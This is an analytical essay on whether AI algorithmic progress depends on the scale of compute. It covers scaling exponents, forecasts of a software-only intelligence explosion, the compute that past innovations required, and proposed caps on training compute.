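In the following invented example, today's method has a scaling exponent of 0.10 and the best possible method has an exponent of 0.15. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the best method could match today's loss with 1,000 times less compute. The last column converts the vertical gap, which is the gap in loss at equal compute, into how much more compute today's method would need to close it.

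| Budget (FLOP) | Reducible loss today | Best possible on that budget | Compute saved at today's loss | Extra compute today's method needs to match the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1.26 | 0.63 | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 10²⁴ | 0.63 | 0.22 | 1,000-fold | 32,000-fold |
| 10²⁷ | 0.32 | 0.08 | 10,000-fold | 1 million-fold |

At 10²⁷ FLOP, the headroom could correctly be described as a 10,000-fold reduction in compute, a million-fold reduction in compute, or a fourfold cut in the reducible loss. The two compute figures differ because they depend on which algorithm's budget is fixed, as does the Transformer's gain over the LSTM.

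Davidson and Houlden say their 6 to 16 orders of magnitude measure the gain in capability with training compute held fixed. They think the possible savings in compute could be much smaller, since nobody could train human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses for a single pass through its network. Cutting 10²⁸ FLOP by 16 orders of magnitude would leave 10¹² FLOP, which by their figures is what a brain does in a millisecond.

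But part of their estimate, the 4 orders of magnitude between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ FLOP, is a saving in compute at a fixed level of skill. To count it as a gain in capability at 10²⁸ FLOP, we have to assume that a method as efficient as the brain at 10²⁴ FLOP would keep its 10,000-fold advantage with 10,000 times the compute. This is true if the two lines are parallel. If the better method has a steeper line, the gain is larger, and if it levels off, the gain is smaller.

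The remaining headroom also depends on how performance is measured. At a fixed amount of compute, better algorithms can't lower a model's loss by more than the reducible loss that remains. Benchmark scores are also limited, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models them as S-shaped curves that flatten near 100%. A model that already answers every question correctly can't score higher, but the compute needed to train it could still fall a great deal.

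Some forecasting models measure software only by how many AI workers it can run on a given amount of compute. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that these models describe growth in the amount of labor but not in intelligence, and suggests treating them as a lower bound on what might happen. Davidson and Houlden include gains in capability. If an improvement speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of software, though they call the assumptions behind this conversion speculative.

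### When one number is enough

A single number would be enough to describe the remaining headroom if the lines were parallel. They are nearly parallel for many changes inside the Transformer, but not for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the Chinchilla rule or data filtering, and probably not for mixture-of-experts. This evidence covers only methods that researchers have already found. The best possible method might differ from today's by many changes of either kind, so the assumption that a single number is enough is unsupported.

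*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with modest budgets catch up with the leaders, treats algorithmic progress as a constant multiplier on compute. It defends this choice on the grounds that a change in the scaling exponent would only multiply one of the model's growth rates. That defense works for forecasts in which compute keeps growing. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a Transformer's loss falls as if an LSTM had compute raised to the power 1.39, so growing a Transformer's compute 4.1-fold a year has the same effect as growing an LSTM's about 7-fold a year. If compute stops growing, progress from the better exponent stops too.

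People who quote one number may mean the headroom for today's largest training runs, which is precise enough if they also say which direction they are measuring in. Davidson and Houlden's main simulation holds compute constant, so using one limit for software is consistent. In a variant, compute grows 4,096-fold over five years, but they still use a single limit, which requires headroom not to depend on scale. A figure for the largest runs also goes out of date as budgets grow. In the invented example above, if budgets grew 4.1-fold a year, the compute that the best method could save would rise about 1.6-fold a year without any change in algorithms.

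### AI improving AI with constant compute

Davidson and Houlden wanted the limit for a forecast of a software-only intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better researchers, and progress speeds up even though total compute stays constant.

In their model, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1, where r is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. They assume that r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. With their median starting r of 1.2 and a limit 11 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after less than 2 orders of magnitude of improvement, so progress would start to slow with five-sixths of the headroom still unused. They estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20%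 chance that it would compress more than ten.

The estimate of r already includes a correction for scale. Davidson and Houlden start from a measured value of 1.4 for image classifiers. They raise it to 4 for gains in capability and post-training, then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow. They then multiply by 9/16 because researchers may have been finding easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, which would not be possible with fixed hardware. The fraction is the ratio of Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for image classifiers to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found at a fixed level of accuracy. This gives 1.7, which a deduction for progress before 2030 lowers to 1.2.

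The figures for language models suggest a slightly larger correction. Forethought calculated from Gundlach and colleagues' data that algorithmic progress since 2017 was about half as fast at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP as it was with growing budgets. Multiplying by 1/2 instead of 9/16 and then making the same deduction gives an r of about 1.0, which is the borderline. Most of the progress at constant compute came from the Transformer, and without an invention of that size, r would be far below 1. The chance of an explosion therefore depends heavily on whether AI researchers could find another such invention at a fixed scale.

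#### Two opposite inferences

Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms draw two opposite conclusions from the history of algorithmic progress. The pessimistic one is that if past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, future progress at constant compute will probably be slower too. The optimistic one is that each new scale may open up improvements that had no value at smaller scales. If compute grew from 10²⁷ to 10³² FLOP and then stopped, an intelligence explosion might draw on algorithms that no researcher could have found before, and past progress would be a poor guide to what they could add.

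Forethought leaves the question open. The optimistic argument mainly widens the range of possible outcomes, because a larger scale might yield few new training methods. The argument rests on loose analogies. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do calculations that no other primate can, and organizing 10,000 people well probably gains more than organizing ten well. Neither comparison shows how many useful training methods become available at 10³² FLOP. The optimistic and pessimistic conclusions could also both be right, with progress slow at any scale that researchers have explored thoroughly and fast just after a large increase in compute.

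*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) gives a simple formula for the pessimistic case, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then rises to 1,000, capability rises 100-fold, to a million, because the better algorithms can now be put to use. With compute fixed, capability cannot exceed T², however good the AI researchers are.

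Cunningham and colleagues present this as an extreme case and offer a counterargument. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to train at those scales. If compute were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. The savings in the nanoGPT speedrun weakly support this, although the speedrun started from a dated recipe, so many known improvements were still available to adopt.

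Cunningham and colleagues describe a later, less encouraging test on the same kind of task, in which the research organization METR had AI agents try to speed up nanoGPT training. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results leveled off at a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human contributors kept finding gains at roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about the best that agents can do, and newer agents may do better.

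#### A larger run from the same total

A company can increase the size of its largest training run even if its total compute stays constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and they cite similar estimates for Chinese developers. At that share, a company could train a model with up to ten times as much compute and use algorithms that are better only at the larger scale.

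This can happen only once, and at the historical growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, a tenfold increase equals about 20 months of growth. It would also take compute away from the experiments that find new algorithms. Faster progress would reduce the compute used in each training run. In one version of their model, Davidson and Houlden halve the length of a run each time the pace of progress doubles, so that new models keep up with new discoveries. At eight times the pace, each run would take an eighth of the time and, on the same chips, use an eighth of the compute.

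The forecasts also differ on whether experiments or researchers limit progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the rate of algorithmic progress as depending on compute for experiments and on how hard new ideas are to find, but not on research labor. If compute for experiments stays constant, algorithms in this model still improve, but more slowly than exponentially. The model rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, so its forecasts are not evidence against one.

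Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how strong the feedback is now. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they think this figure is rising. The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved for a given research effort. Their evidence includes Gundlach and colleagues' rates of 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Using the slower rate instead of the faster one would more than double the threshold.

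### What small experiments can find

Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would make new algorithms less valuable and also harder to discover, because small tests can miss gains that depend on scale. Their own results include an exception, since the Transformer's gain was large enough to notice even in tiny models. The Chinchilla rule was much harder to see because it saves little compute between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. DeepMind used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model to confirm it.

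Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute such discoveries have taken. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each, added up the compute used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the hardware's speed in trillions of operations a second.

| Innovation | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP a second) |
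|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, which splits a model's memory across processors (2020) | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no total compute. Many of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers can test them without training a whole model, though they may need many processors. Among the rest, the compute used for experiments grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that growth continued, the median innovation of 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP.

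Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed with limited computing resources. Limiting them to the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 10²¹ FLOP, would have ruled out about half, as would limiting them to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Eight H100s could do 10²¹ operations in under two days at full speed, so a limit on hardware restricts total compute much less than it may seem to.

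His method leaves out failed experiments and later papers that tested an idea at larger scale, and these omissions matter most for gains that small tests miss. In the other direction, researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner. The count also gives a minor component the same weight as the Transformer. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of gains at 2023 budgets, the cap at GPT-2's compute would have allowed the most valuable invention on the list, but a developer under that cap could not have used most of its value.

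Forethought's notes argue the opposite, that discovery gets easier as compute grows. More compute widens the advantage of an algorithm with a steeper slope, so researchers need less skill to notice it. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a well-built one, and its value would be obvious. By this argument, more compute partly replaces good judgment about which ideas to pursue.

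### Caps on training compute

Some proposals for slowing the development of advanced AI would cap the compute used in any single training run. Forethought discusses one that sets the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal's drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so a fixed cap would allow steadily more capable models. They conclude that governments would also have to restrict research into algorithms.

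Forethought argues that scale-dependent progress weakens the case for restricting research. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a training run at a compute cap would, after five years, match a run using 243 times as much compute with today's algorithms. If efficiency at constant compute doubled only every 13 months, the multiple would be about 25. At that slower rate, the cap would hold back capabilities for longer, so a ban on research would be less necessary. A cap would also make it harder to catch up through distillation, since nobody could train new, larger models for smaller ones to learn from.

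The objection is that the slower rate comes from a period when developers could always use more compute. Cunningham and colleagues' argument about fixed compute also applies to a cap, because researchers who could not scale up would concentrate on methods that work below it. Barnett makes the same point about scarcity. The 13-month figure was also calculated at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the proposed cap, and leaves out post-training. Nobody has measured the rate of progress at a constant 10²⁴ FLOP.

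Another proposal, AI 2040, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought expects this to fail, because larger runs would make scale-dependent improvements both more valuable and easier to notice. The strength of this argument depends on how much the old and new methods differ in slope. Over those six orders of magnitude, a gain like the Transformer's over the LSTM would grow almost 50-fold with the older network's budget fixed, while one like mixture-of-experts would grow about 4-fold by Tian and colleagues' formula. A modest gain like the second could still be hard to spot. If discovering it takes very large experiments, regulators might also be able to control it by supervising the few organizations that can run them.

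Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute, whether from regulation or from shortages of chips or energy, to slow algorithmic progress substantially. Barnett, by contrast, concludes that caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the invention of new methods, and that export controls on chips would probably not stop rival countries from developing algorithms. The two claims partly concern different limits, since Barnett's caps apply to research experiments, while much of the slowdown Gundlach and colleagues describe comes from being unable to train large models. A cap on final training runs could leave most experiments untouched and still make the resulting algorithms much less useful. Barnett's trend also suggests that a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on experiments, which would have allowed nearly all past innovations, could begin to slow research by 2028.
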